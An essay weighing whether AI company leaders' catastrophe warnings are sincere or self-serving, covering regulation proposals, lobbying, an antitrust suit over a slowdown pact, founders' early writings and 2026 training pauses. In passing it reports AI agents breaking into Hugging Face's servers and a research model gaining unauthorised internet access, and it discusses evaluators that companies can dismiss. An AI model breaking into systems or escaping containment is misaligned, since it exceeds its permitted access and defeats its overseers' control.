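In May 2023, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement, Sam Altman told a U.S. Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. The same month, OpenAI wrote that companies and open-source projects below a high threshold of capability should not need licenses or audits. This exemption answers the complaint about ten-person startups, but it doesn't help a challenger to OpenAI, which would have to cross the threshold to compete. The cost of applying for a license would hardly matter to a company that spends a billion dollars on training a model, but delay or an official's power to refuse might. Stigler's airlines had the same protection, because their regulator never let newcomers into the market.

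Mandatory testing raises similar issues. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that a qualified outside body test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei also asked for safeguards against political favoritism, which would matter to a challenger with fewer political allies in Washington.

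A law that applies above a set level of computing power makes a rich startup with no customers pay for the same tests as Anthropic, while a revenue limit would exempt it. Because computing gets cheaper, more companies cross a fixed computing limit each year, so a rule that covers four giants when it passes may later cover dozens of smaller companies unless legislators raise the limit. Revenue limits aren't a complete solution either. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, January 2026) notes that startups dispute that the $500 million revenue limits in SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act really spare them. One possible reason is that a startup's larger customers may demand the same paperwork even if the law doesn't.

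The critics' best evidence concerns open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Some developers, including Meta and several in China, have published their models' weights for free, and a ten-person startup can build a product on one of these models without paying Anthropic or OpenAI. If a law stopped developers from publishing such models, the startup would have to buy access from a company that keeps its weights secret. Miller predicted this, and it is a more serious danger to the startup than the cost of testing, because the startup would never have to take the test.

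Two parts of Amodei's June proposal would be very hard for these developers to comply with. He wants the release of an unsafe model to be "blocked or reversed," but nobody can reverse the release of a file that thousands of people have copied. He also wants companies with advanced models to protect their weights from theft, but he doesn't explain how a company that gives its weights away could do this. In his post on X, he says that the right rules would allow open-weight models while addressing their particular risks. Rules could do this by applying the duties only to the most capable models, but the most capable open-weight models are the ones that take business from Anthropic.

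There is a good safety argument for treating open-weight models differently, because a developer can't withdraw one after release if it turns out to have a dangerous ability. So the same clause would protect both the public and Anthropic's sales. The Montreal Protocol similarly protected the ozone layer and DuPont's sales.

The proposal for embedded evaluators in Amodei's September plan is close to a textbook case of raising rivals' costs. Anthropic had already promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, so a law requiring this of everyone would cost it almost nothing extra. Its competitors would have to open their offices and expose trade secrets. But any company that adopts a precaution before the law requires it has this advantage, even if it acted purely out of conscience.

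Karpf objects instead that the evaluators would be too weak. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cited as a precedent, have the government's backing. Evaluators invited by Anthropic would either earn salaries as high as Anthropic's from people with a financial stake in the company, or earn far less than the Anthropic staff they work beside and eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

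Evaluators without real power would protect the whole industry by making stronger oversight seem unnecessary. This differs from the kind of capture Andreessen described, because it wouldn't drive any competitor out of business. The Federal Aviation Administration, Amodei's favorite model for AI regulation, has had this problem. It let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Amodei could answer much of Karpf's objection by supporting a law under which a public agency chose and paid the evaluators. His September essay goes part of the way by asking governments to require evaluators at other leading companies.

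Limits on the pace of progress are the hardest proposal to judge, because Amodei has described their effect on business in two ways. In the September essay, he wrote that coordinated pacing would provide more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage." In the post on X, he wrote that pacing, at least as Anthropic would prefer to do it, "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs" because it would restrain the best models and let others catch up. Both can be true if the first statement is about the leaders' positions relative to one another and the second is about their lead over everyone else. Which effect is larger depends on who must obey the limit. Slowing every developer equally would preserve the current ranking, which benefits the leaders, while slowing only the leaders would shrink their lead. Amodei says he wants the limit to apply only to the leaders, and his critics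 could reasonably ask him to put that into a bill.

### What the companies asked legislators for

OpenAI has often lobbied against strict rules, which is evidence against the view that developers mainly want laws that protect them from rivals. In September 2022, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, OpenAI sent European officials a paper that *Time* magazine published the following June. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the model it was then selling, was not in itself a high-risk system. It also objected to wording that might have put general-purpose models into the law's most heavily regulated category, and the final draft left that wording out. In May 2023, about a week after he asked the Senate for licensing, Altman suggested that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the law, though he soon took this back.

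In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have made developers test these models for catastrophic risks and take precautions against them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, even though it would supposedly have protected them from competitors. OpenAI said that the federal government should handle such matters. Andreessen's firm, which invests in startups that the bill would supposedly have crushed, opposed it too.

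Anthropic asked for changes to the bill that would have weakened the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, and got some of them. It then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, without quite endorsing it. Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give people a false sense of security about small ones. Exempting smaller models answers the complaint about capture, but it can also give opponents another objection.

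SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, mostly requires developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before he signed. OpenAI wrote to him that August asking that California treat companies as compliant if they already followed federal or European rules, which would have saved OpenAI work. Anthropic also supported the RAISE Act and, in 2026, a similar law in Illinois.

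The history of SB 53 is better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than of the industry's as a whole, but it isn't very strong evidence even for Anthropic, which already published most of what the law requires. A company that wanted to look responsible without changing much would have supported SB 53 and hesitated over the stricter SB 1047. A sincere company would have done the same if it doubted that anyone knew enough in 2024 to write detailed rules, which is how Amodei explains his mixed feelings about the earlier bill.

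OpenAI's record is hard to reconcile with the idea that it wanted strict rules to keep out rivals. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval to release AI models would be disastrous for America's lead in AI, which amounted to arguing against his own proposal from two years earlier. The record fits much better with the cruder suspicion that a company can call for regulation in general because that is popular, then resist each particular bill because complying is expensive. Critics who accuse OpenAI of both regulatory capture and hypocrisy need to say which bills it supported to shut out rivals and which it only pretended to want.

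The AI industry also funded election campaigns on both sides of the debate over regulation. Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opened in 2025 with more than $100 million to fight state AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation. Brockman's spending would be against his own financial interests if strict rules enriched all the leading developers.

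### The accusation that developers formed a cartel

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, in violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements among competitors. This version of the charge doesn't depend on legislation, because a cartel can hold back its products on its own. If four rivals each spend billions to keep up with one another, they could all save money by slowing down together, and none would lose its position.

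Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, summarizes the complaint's timeline. Within about an hour of Amodei's essay, Musk posted that "Dario is right." Altman then wrote that he agreed on the need "to pace the frontier," and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward. The plaintiffs also point to a working group that they say had met regularly since July. That month, senior employees of several developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. The signatories also asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

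Cartels usually try to hide, but every fact in this complaint comes from an executive's public statement or a press report, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei had written that the companies would need a narrow government waiver for some of their safety conversations. The plaintiffs treat this as proof that he knew the conversations might be illegal. Altman had answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before beginning, which the plaintiffs treat as proof of intent. Speaking openly therefore carried a legal risk, since Amodei's request for permission became evidence against him even though it looks like the conduct of someone trying to obey the law.

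The plaintiffs argue that subscribers are harmed because they pay the same monthly price for models that improve more slowly than they would under competition. They concede that no such effect has shown up in the products yet, and it may be hard to find. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted on September 16 that nobody had said which forthcoming model would be delayed by the new caution. If the executives only agreed with an opinion, they neither harmed subscribers nor made the public safer.

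American law treats lobbying for a protective rule differently from agreeing privately to the same restraint. In 1961 the Supreme Court considered a publicity campaign by railroads for laws that would hurt truckers, and held that asking the government for such laws doesn't violate the Sherman Act, even if the aim is to harm a competitor. The plaintiffs accept this and object only to a private agreement, not to AI companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, or to any one company slowing down by itself. A 1978 precedent helps them more. In that case the Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding among engineers. The society had argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, and the Court answered that nobody can defend a restraint on competition by saying that competition itself is harmful.

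The AI companies can reply that courts often let competitors set safety standards together. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument about a waiver suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether the law should treat an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or as something that needs special protection. One answer it offered was that no exemption is needed, because existing principles can already identify genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. Sharing safety test results is easy to defend on this view, but a joint limit on how good next year's models may be is much closer to the engineers' ban.

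The court has not decided anything yet. As of early October, all four companies had received the complaint, but none had answered it. Their answers were due in the middle of that month. The judge had not approved the case as a class action on behalf of other subscribers, and had scheduled a first conference for December 23.

Meanwhile the companies' request for an antitrust exemption became a political fight. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to add one to the annual defense bill. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both safety regulation and an exemption from competition law (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October the administration called the request "moat-digging." Hanley and Rao (2026), at the other end of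 the political spectrum, called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Asking for both a law and an agreement is consistent and tells us very little about a company's motives, though Ferguson's suspicion is understandable. A company that sincerely fears a race wants everyone to slow down, and either a law or an agreement could achieve that. A cartel would also want both, because four companies that made an agreement would lose customers to any developer outside it, and a law can bind the outsiders.

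Amodei publicly asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described the companies as seeking a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. If the companies asked officials for much more than he did publicly, his critics have a point. Publishing the text of the request could show whether they did.

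The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, doesn't think the danger is invented. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he said that AI "could kill us all" if self-serving private agreements control its safety. He stands to earn a great deal if the plaintiffs win, since the law triples their damages, but his position is coherent, and like Karpf, he objects to letting the industry police itself.

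### Choosing a rule

The capture argument can be a reason to give a company's warning less weight, but it can't show that the danger is imaginary. What OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face's servers doesn't depend on Anthropic's profits, just as the number of smokers who got cancer didn't depend on Philip Morris's. Andreessen does think that fears of AI killing everyone are mistaken, but he argued for this separately from his bootlegger argument, saying that AI is mathematics and code and has no desires of its own.

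The argument is much more useful to a legislator writing a bill, who can use it to change a proposal from Anthropic and then accept it without trusting the company. Miller's fears about testing costs are a reason to exempt small companies or charge by size, and Karpf's fears are a reason for the government to hire the evaluators. Frazier suggests that AI laws should expire unless legislators renew them and should pay for data on whether they work, which would help with protections from rivals that nobody noticed at the start.

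Some safety rules may unavoidably protect AI companies from rivals. If the most capable open-weight models are too dangerous to publish, a ban on publishing them will still send customers to Anthropic and OpenAI, however carefully legislators draft it. Legislators would then have to decide whether the added safety is worth the higher prices and the greater power of a few companies. That depends on how likely and how bad a catastrophe is, and they should get those estimates from people who don't sell closed models.

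The remedies that companies leave out are also relevant. Karpf cited former FTC chair Lina Khan on how much more aggressively the agency could hold AI companies responsible for the harm their products do. Making developers pay for damage would cost the largest ones most, since they have the most users and the most money to lose. Amodei's June proposal lists testing, a government power to block models, security standards and prompt reporting of incidents, but doesn't mention liability.

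## Do the leaders' earlier words and present conduct show that they believe the warnings?

Leaders of an AI company may lobby for safety rules because they fear AI or because they fear competition, so lobbying is an uncertain guide to what they believe. Their own histories may be a better guide. Several of them warned about dangerous AI years before they sold any, and a warning given in 2013 was not meant to raise share prices in 2026. Since then, they have repeatedly had to decide whether to keep building technology they say frightens them.

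### Before they sold AI

On October 27, 2013, Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, met staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to argue about its strategy. MIRI was a small nonprofit that already thought AI might wipe out humanity. OpenAI would not exist for another two years, or Anthropic for another seven. MIRI published an edited 62-page transcript of the meeting (MIRI 2014).

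Much of what Amodei said was skeptical. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher, described an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile and, once powerful enough, covers the world with smiling faces. Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI." He argued that to make people smile, it would need a detailed understanding of what pleases them, so it would be odd for its designers to give it such a crude goal. In a separate summary of the disagreements, MIRI (2014) recorded that he found this class of failures implausible. He also suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world might understand it too poorly to do so.

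He did agree, though, that an error in an AI that rewrites itself could change its purpose, and he thought an AI would be dangerous if it built people's reactions into its plans.

Amodei moved into AI in 2014, and in 2016, while at Google, he was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper deals with accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because nobody told it not to, and sets aside extreme scenarios as mostly unnecessary to the discussion. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, points to this work as a sign that he was trying to address AI's risks long before Anthropic. The paper supports that claim, but it does not warn of extinction.

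Sam Altman's early warnings were much stronger. In early 2015, when he was president of the startup investment firm Y Combinator, his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He wrote that such an AI might kill people without hating them, as we kill bacteria when we wash our hands, just because it wanted the resources they use. A few days later, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he asked every government to regulate the technology. He wanted a new American agency to monitor companies' progress and suggested that, beyond a certain point, developers should work only on computers cut off from any network.

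Elon Musk warned of the danger at least as loudly. The *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes him calling superintelligence "our greatest existential threat," and he was saying much the same in 2014. By August 2015, he had given $10 million for research on the danger, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). OpenAI didn't exist yet, but Musk wasn't a complete outsider, because he had invested in DeepMind and his car company was developing self-driving software.

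The record of DeepMind's founders is harder to use. Shane Legg, who started the company with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, called AI the "no.1 risk for this century," as quoted in *LessWrong and AI risk mentioned in a Business Insider*. But he said this in an interview in 2011, a year after the founding according to NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, so it fails a strict test of timing. His 2008 doctoral thesis passes. He ended it by urging people to prepare carefully for superintelligent machines and so perhaps avert disaster. Legg told TIME that he used to bring up advanced AI and its risks to see how people reacted, because many found the idea "completely bonkers." If so, talking about the danger was not an easy way to impress people then.

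Hassabis's best-known early signs of concern date from after he had a company. When he and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, they reportedly asked for an ethics board and a ban on military uses. The request may well have been sincere, but it can't show what he believed before he had a commercial interest in AI.

Altman's and Amodei's early warnings also came partly from the same conversation, so the two men aren't independent witnesses. At the end of his second post, Altman thanked the people who had read drafts, "especially Dario." He also thanked Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who had both been in the room with Amodei in 2013.

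### Alexander's argument from timing

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), Scott Alexander used this kind of record to answer people who think the warnings are a scheme to raise share prices or shut out competitors. He wrote that the leaders gave "the exact same warnings before they had AI companies." A motive can't explain what someone said before they had it. Amodei, for example, couldn't have been promoting Anthropic at MIRI in 2013, because the company didn't exist yet.

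Alexander isn't neutral, since he has worried about AI for more than a decade and helped the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI's dangers, write its best-known scenario. But he is also a critic of OpenAI. Within a week of its launch, he published *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) on Slate Star Codex. It includes a parable in which leaders mail instructions for nuclear technology to every household so that no one country can monopolize it, and the world promptly blows up.

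His argument is at its best against the charge that Amodei designed his policies to protect Anthropic. In July 2017, when he was an employee of OpenAI, Amodei told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he hoped AI organizations could cooperate on safety even as more of them joined the field. The same year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed that OpenAI build a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. Amodei's plan of September 2026 has much the same outline, with an agreement among companies and then one among governments. Critics call that plan a way to preserve Anthropic's lead, but in 2017 there was no Anthropic. (OpenAI was then well behind Google, and a lab that is behind also benefits if the leader agrees to cooperate.)

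But Amodei has not always given "the exact same warnings." In 2013 he mostly doubted the disasters others described to him, whereas in 2026 he forecast that AI agents might take over the internet within a year.

That change is awkward for his defenders however they explain it. If he has believed the same thing all along, his belief may be sincere, but it isn't a response to anything he has seen inside Anthropic. If he started as a skeptic and grew more worried as the models improved, his opinion is worth more, because it seems to have followed the evidence. But he also became very rich over the same years, so the timing no longer rules out a financial influence. The transcript fits the second account better, and the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 at least give him a reason for alarm unrelated to money.

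The early record also doesn't show whether the founders were right, partly because founders are an unusual group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 computer scientists in 2010 expected AI to become immensely powerful within their lifetimes. If one in ten of those 100 founded an AI company, and one in a hundred of the other 900 did, there would be 19 founders, and 10 of them would hold a belief that only a tenth of the field shared. All of them could be sincere, and the numbers would be the same even if the belief were false.

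This sort of selection better explains why founders think AI will be powerful than why they think it will be dangerous. An enthusiast who saw no danger would have had even more reason to start a company. But fear was itself a reason for founding OpenAI and Anthropic.

People can also hold on to a conclusion after the reasons for it have gone out of date. Altman's argument in 2015 was largely about programs that pursue a goal in ways their makers didn't predict, and he imagined that someone would eventually tell a program to survive and reproduce. He thought AI had made little progress on learning or creativity. The models OpenAI sells today began with a method he didn't mention, predicting the next word in vast amounts of text. Some of his argument still applies, since developers still train models toward goals and still get results they didn't expect. But a person who made up his mind in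 2015 could keep repeating the conclusion without checking how much of the argument still applies.

### When they chose to say it

Altman's public alarm has risen and fallen a good deal, though even a sincere believer can choose when to speak up. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, contrasts his 2015 post with his 2023 testimony to Congress, where he listed concerns such as privacy and disinformation but not extinction. He told the senators, though, that the technology could go "quite wrong," and he signed the extinction statement two weeks later. In 2025 he argued against making developers get approval for new models. By September 2026 he was telling the UN that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable.

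His belief may never have changed. The 2015 posts are good evidence that he once held it, but they don't explain why he voiced it so strongly in the month when OpenAI was preparing to sell shares. The break-in at Hugging Face could explain that, and so could the planned share sale. Alexander himself says that the companies' warnings have recently "crescendoed," and old documents can't explain why they intensified.

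Other leaders have changed course too. In February 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote, Google dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons. Eleven years earlier, he and his co-founders had reportedly asked for a ban on military uses. In 2023 Musk signed the letter asking for a six-month pause and started an AI company, and in 2026 he endorsed Amodei's slowdown. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) quotes him as saying that when many people at Anthropic and OpenAI call their models very dangerous, "I think we should believe them." Musk competes with both companies, so he lost nothing by accepting their testimony against their own products.

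Altman's motives may not have been very different in 2015. About three months after his first post, he was proposing what became OpenAI. That June, at a conference held by Airbnb, he said AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime, according to *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015). He also mentioned that he had just invested in a company doing AI safety research. So he was warning about AI before OpenAI existed, but he could already see money in it. The remark suggests he believed AI would be both dangerous and profitable, a possibility that people on each side of this argument tend to forget.

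### What they wrote to each other

Private messages ought to be better evidence than blog posts, because people don't usually write them to impress the public. Many became available after Musk sued Altman and OpenAI, accusing them of betraying the company's origins as a nonprofit. A jury rejected the $150 billion lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). *OpenAI Email Archives* combines emails from the case with others that OpenAI put on its blog in 2024. Each side had reason to release messages that helped it, so the collection is not a fair sample of what these people wrote.

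Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message of May 25, 2015, in which Altman first raised the idea of OpenAI with Musk. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had decided "almost definitely not." If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world but give its staff startup-like pay if the project succeeded.

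So Altman was already using the argument from racing in a private email, and didn't invent it to answer his critics in 2026. But he was writing to a billionaire who was known to fear AI and distrust Google's plans for it, and he wanted the man's help. He might have written the same email without believing the argument.

Musk was already convinced of the danger. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes him writing in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if the company won. According to his colleagues Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, he feared that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship." By 2017 they had the same fear about Musk, and warned him that OpenAI's proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI," according to an email published by OpenAI and reported in ABC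 News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. They also wondered whether Altman wanted to be chief executive because of "political goals."

In private, these men were very often afraid of each other. The emails are strong evidence that they expected AI to bring enormous power long before there was a product to hype, which counts against any theory that they secretly thought the technology was a gimmick. The emails are weaker evidence that they expected AI itself to kill everyone, because somebody who only wanted to own the most valuable invention in history would also have worried about who built it first.

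Hedley's memory of 2017 bears more directly on whether the warnings were good for business. He told *The New Yorker*, in a passage that Alexander quotes, that Brockman couldn't see how a coalition of labs would help OpenAI beat its competitors, and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" If warnings of a catastrophic race had been an obvious way to attract investors, we might expect Brockman to have noticed. But Hedley was recalling a conversation from nine years earlier, and he has since campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. Even if such warnings didn't attract investors in 2017, they could do so in 2026.

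In sworn testimony for the lawsuit, OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether she thought that was true, she said "no," according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Murati now runs a competing AI company, but she risked prosecution if she lied. Her testimony casts more doubt on Altman's honesty than on his fear of superintelligence, since he could fear a future model and still think that reviewing this one was a waste of time. But her account matters to anyone who relies on his word about an unreleased model.

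*The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) adds a little evidence. It relays an Axios report from October 2026 that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of scenarios and treat none as inevitable. Businesses rarely spend executives' time preparing for events they consider imaginary, so the planning suggests real concern about a large accident. It doesn't suggest that the companies were preparing for extinction, because a plan for a public revolt assumes that the public survives. The executives also reportedly hoped to influence the rules that legislators would adopt afterward, so they weren't planning only for the public's benefit.

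### Why they keep building

A common objection to the warnings is that anyone who believed them would stop. Jason Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, wrote that it takes "mental gymnastics" to reconcile the companies' reports of their own accidents with what Altman and Amodei say. In mid-September, Legum saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its development. Karpf wrote that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public."

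Karpf's version is the most careful, because he thinks Amodei is sincere, though he doesn't extend this to Altman or Musk. He claims that Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions," and people do put other things they want ahead of their sincere beliefs. A man who believes that his drinking may kill him can go on drinking for years. His conduct shows how much he cares about the danger compared with the drink, not that he thinks alcohol is harmless.

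Developers answer that stopping would achieve little. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese labs would carry on, and perhaps the only change would be that a less careful company led the field. Amodei's November essay adds that Anthropic improves its competitors' behavior. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top." He also thinks a pause is undesirable because of AI's benefits and because authoritarian states might build it first. He believes careful developers can make AI safe, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise.

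Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company's leaders think the chance of catastrophe is 20% if they quit and 18% if they stay and make their rivals more careful. They should stay, even though 18% is a dreadful risk. Someone who fully believed the warnings could therefore build AI with a clear conscience, so the fact that Amodei builds it is weak evidence that he doesn't believe them.

But the company's presence also makes everyone else hurry. If this adds three percentage points to the risk, the total with the company in the race is 21%, and its leaders should quit. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe to within three points, and the leaders making the estimate become billionaires if they decide to stay. Staying also requires nothing of them that an ordinary ambitious company wouldn't do. The racing reply may be true, but it would appeal just as much to a company that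 had no fear of AI, and every competitor can use the same excuse.

The reply has led to new companies that were supposed to make a dangerous race safer but also gave existing companies another rival to keep up with. Altman and Musk started OpenAI partly because they didn't trust Google with the technology. Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 with colleagues who wanted to put more emphasis on safety, and Musk founded another company in 2023 after falling out with Altman.

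People who shared the fear advised against this from the start. Yudkowsky and Soares say on their book's website that they told Altman and Musk, before OpenAI existed, that founding it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They say they also advised Amodei against his push to make AI systems larger. They now have an interest in selling a book that calls for a stop, but the two sides evidently had similar beliefs about the danger and drew opposite conclusions. Believing in a catastrophe doesn't settle whether to build, and the founders could have chosen not to.

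Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, identifies a weak point in Amodei's reasoning. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could influence its rivals from second place without advancing the frontier itself. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is drawing others into a race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices, and that its best practices are still "woefully inadequate." He also thinks Anthropic sometimes sacrifices its own interests to do the right thing, and sometimes doesn't.

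The stock market listing raises the same problem, because a company needs money to stay at the frontier, and both a sincere believer in the racing reply and a less worried founder would want to raise it. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion. Karpf's remark would count for more if the listing had made the models more dangerous, for instance by giving shareholders the power to demand faster releases. Anthropic's structure largely prevents that. Fortune reported in October that a trust whose trustees may not directly hold company stock elects most of the board, and that a single share controlled by the founders decides almost everything else. But the structure can't prevent the money from paying for larger models sooner.

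Developers could make the racing reply easier to test by saying what would change their minds. Amodei promises to stop if he concludes that safe AI is impossible, but he sets no measurable condition for concluding that. If a company named in advance the test result that would make it stop training, and let outsiders run the test, it would give up the freedom to keep finding reasons to continue.

### The pauses of 2026

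Building AI tells us little about whether developers believe their warnings, so what they have given up is more useful evidence. Economists call an act a costly signal if someone who holds a belief loses less by it than someone who only pretends to. For a developer who fears AI, delaying a model gives time to make it safer, which partly makes up for the lost sales, while a pretender gets only good publicity. So we have to ask whether the publicity alone would have justified each sacrifice.

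OpenAI twice paused some model training. Axios reported on August 18 that OpenAI would halt some reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It described this second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November.

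A company that didn't believe the warnings would probably have paused in September too. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and another escape would have been a disaster for a company about to sell shares, whatever its leaders thought about extinction. The pause was also useful publicity. Altman spoke to the Security Council three days into it, and OpenAI's spokesperson cited it when the Associated Press asked about the company's motives.

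The changes that OpenAI kept after the pause are somewhat better evidence. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, close to what Altman had proposed in 2015, and has a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These precautions remain a burden on the company after press attention fades. But a prudent company would take the same precautions against hacking alone, so they show that OpenAI takes loss of control seriously on the scale of a break-in and are weaker evidence that it takes anything larger seriously.

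Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as damage control. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company would wait at least six weeks, until January, to start the main training of its next model, and would use the time to improve security and alignment (whether a model reliably does what its makers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

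Releasing its next model six weeks late would cost Anthropic about $390 million if the delay reduced sales by 5% over that period. This estimate is based on its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. The 5% is a guess, and the loss could be much larger if customers left for a better model and didn't come back. $390 million is a lot to spend on a few days of favorable headlines, but Anthropic could afford it, having just raised more than 200 times as much.

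An insincere company would most likely have kept training. If late chips or unfinished data had put it behind schedule, it would have described the delay as a safety measure. Outsiders can't easily rule out that this happened. Records showing that Anthropic had the computers ready in November and left them idle, or used them for safety research, would make the delay much stronger evidence of sincerity.

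The timing of the announcement is weak evidence either way. Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading. A company that used caution to attract investors would have announced the delay before selling them shares, so the timing counts a little against the advertising theory. But it also fits a company that expected caution to frighten investors and waited until it had their money.

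In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, roughly a twentieth of the length of the delay. The estimate is plausible because rivals keep training and Anthropic continues its own smaller-scale research. The group takes AI catastrophe very seriously, so it has no obvious reason to understate the delay's effect, though it may want to push Anthropic toward a longer one.

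The estimate measures how much the delay helps the world, not how much Anthropic gives up. A sacrifice can be sincere and nearly useless, as when a single household gives up its car to slow climate change. The estimate does suggest that the delay will matter mainly if other companies copy it. Both a sincere leader and one who hoped to slow down competitors would want that and say so publicly. If no one follows and Anthropic delays its next model anyway, it will become harder to believe that the aim was to slow down competitors.

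### Evaluators and equity

Amodei promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and in November he wrote that the company had begun working with them. By starting within about two months, Anthropic ruled out the easiest kind of insincerity, which would have been to take credit for the promise and then spend a year discussing the terms. It also took a risk by letting outsiders read its internal messages, which a company with something to hide should not want.

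The risk a company takes by letting in evaluators depends on what they are allowed to do. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges on METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and that Amodei gave as an example of a suitable evaluator. Gyges argues that METR has no power over Anthropic that Anthropic can't take back. An insincere company would choose exactly this arrangement, in which evaluators can look at everything but the company can dismiss them if they cause trouble. The arrangement would be a much more convincing sign of sincerity if a contract let the evaluators publish their findings without permission. The evaluators could also check whether the six-week delay was really about safety.

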